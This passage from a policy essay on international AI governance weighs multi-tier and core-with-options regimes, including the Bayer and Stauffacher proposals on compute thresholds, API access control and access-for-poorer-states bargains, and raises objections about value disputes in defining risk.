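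Extra time will not settle a disagreement about religion, family and sexuality, so multi-speed is the worst fit for commitment 5. A multi-tier regime would rank C lower for its opinion. If C stays out, A loses very little, but some people in C may lose a lot. A government's opt-out does not show what a gay teenager would want from a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues found a wide range of views within each country they studied and warn that a model that defaults to the national average may stereotype its users.

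One alternative is to let each user choose, within the limits of local law. C's government could refuse that too. A could still hold C to the human rights treaties C has ratified, which would be easier to defend than asking C to accept A's norms on the family.

None of the five commitments requires a permanent outer circle, but one could still develop if B never became secure enough to use the shared library of pathogen tests, or if the core states developed the tests without B. United Nations University warns of a two-tier landscape in which some countries control the technology and others must follow their rules. It recommends mutual recognition of core safety standards, and technical standards that countries with few regulators can adopt without building complex systems of their own.

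### Proposals for a core with options

A compulsory core with optional additions is an old idea in Europe. In 1995 nine academics proposed such a model in a report for the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European research network. Every EU member would accept a "common base" built around the single market. Members could also form "open partnerships" on other subjects, which the rest could choose to join. The bare-bones EU that Demertzis and colleagues proposed in 2018 is similar, and the European Social Charter shows that a menu with a compulsory minimum can last.

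The base of the CEPR plan was attractive in itself because members wanted access to one another's markets. A core of AI safety duties, by contrast, consists mostly of burdens. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, tries to solve this by choosing a goal that no government could reject. States would begin at "level zero", an agreement to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. The text would not mention human rights or constitutional values, because Bayer thinks that organisations that avoid discussing values, such as technical standards bodies, cooperate more successfully.

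A new organisation would watch for the development of artificial general intelligence, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises. It could later add optional protocols on other goals. Governments could veto its basic ethical standards, and large AI companies would also take part.

Bayer also wants the organisation to control access to the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which software usually reaches advanced models. Companies would have to register their most powerful APIs in a central repository and sign a contract, and those that broke the rules could lose their access keys. This could work for models that stay on a company's servers, but downloaded models can be run without a key.

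*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, offers a more detailed plan. Its three layers match the five commitments fairly well.

| Layer | What it covers | Closest commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Binding core | Loss of human control, and misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm | 1 and 2 |
| Voluntary technical cooperation | Shared testing methods, common formats for incident reports, mutual recognition of assessments | The checks behind all five |
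| National discretion | Rules on deployment and content, data policy, industrial strategy | 3, 4 and 5 |

The core would apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations and have capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations. The UN's scientific panel would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing.

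Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject any such core unless it comes with access to AI, since the leading states would otherwise seem to be denying others the technology they already have. The plan therefore includes help with adapting open models to local languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Stauffacher compares this offer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. Many poorer countries think that promise was not properly kept, so Stauffacher wants the access to AI to be "real, funded, and early".

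The plan's binding core duties fit badly with its voluntary methods for testing whether a system meets them. If C could choose its own weapons test, its signature on commitment 2 would mean much less. Open models also give B independence but make safeguards easier to remove. The regime could limit public funding to open models below the threshold, but B would then get the older or weaker systems while A kept the best.

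The precedent is also less encouraging than Stauffacher suggests. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and Stauffacher treats this as proof that states can govern a narrow top tier together. But those standards are not legally binding and work because governments choose to put them into national law. A government that trusts its own AI developers might choose not to do the same with AI standards.

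States could also do without a single core. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects several institutions, some for everyone and some for small groups, to divide up tasks such as scientific assessment, standards, access and security. This would avoid years of treaty negotiations and let states choose partners for each task. The paper admits that the result could be incoherent and that dissatisfied states could choose whichever forum they liked best. That would be a nuisance for disclosure commitments but a more serious problem for weapons commitments, because C could pick the institution with the weakest test.

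### Three objections to a common core

A core that everyone must accept cannot contain more than the most reluctant state will sign. The veto in Bayer's scheme makes this almost certain for ethical standards. If C refused the weapons rule, as it does in the crossed lists, the core would contain only commitment 1, and C might agree to that only if the wording stayed vague.

Supporters can reply that a short list can still be demanding, since negotiators can ask for more on each subject when they have two to settle instead of twenty. States that want further commitments can make them among themselves. The core can also start without every state. Because Stauffacher's threshold covers only the most powerful systems, most of the work would fall to the few countries where companies train them.

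That reply addresses the number of states but not their willingness to sign. The few countries that matter include the United States and China, and either could make the core nearly worthless by refusing. Access to AI might persuade B, but it offers nothing to countries that already have the best models. They would need other reasons to sign, such as fear of an accident or of each other's systems.

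The same countries would have the most influence over what the core contains. A could include weapons because it fears them, and leave out lost jobs or poor safeguards in B's languages because those harms fall on B. It could also press for a threshold that suits its own developers. As Stauffacher notes, a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries were party to none of the major AI governance initiatives, so many states like B have had little practice shaping such rules.

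Stauffacher defends the core on the grounds that a rule based on what a system can do applies equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. This would make the core neutral once it exists, but A's influence matters most earlier, when states decide which dangers to include. A review by the UN panel would help only a little, because the panel can advise but not decide. B would be safer with a voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's, under which changes need majorities among both richer and poorer members. B could also insist that its duties begin only as the promised access arrives.

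Finally, disputes about values can return when governments define risk. Bayer concedes that even preventing a catastrophe presupposes the value of human life and civilisation. Hardly any government would dispute that, but they would disagree about what "harm" and "misuse" mean. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's 2023 rules on generative AI are meant to keep false and harmful material out of chatbots' answers, including content about subverting the state. A government with that idea of harm could ask the regime to treat political criticism as a security risk. Similarly, A could declare C's views on the role of women unsafe. If safety training is why the answers on gender equality didn't shift in the *PLURAL* experiments, developers have already built one view of gender equality into their models.

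Drafters could reduce the problem by defining the core through physical outcomes, such as mass deaths, and by requiring a large majority to add a new risk. Some items on Stauffacher's list would still be hard to define, because states will not agree on which military uses of AI count as misuse. Biological and chemical weapons are easier, since nearly every country has renounced them by treaty. A first core could cover those weapons, along with the correction and shutdown of AI systems, and leave other military uses to separate talks.
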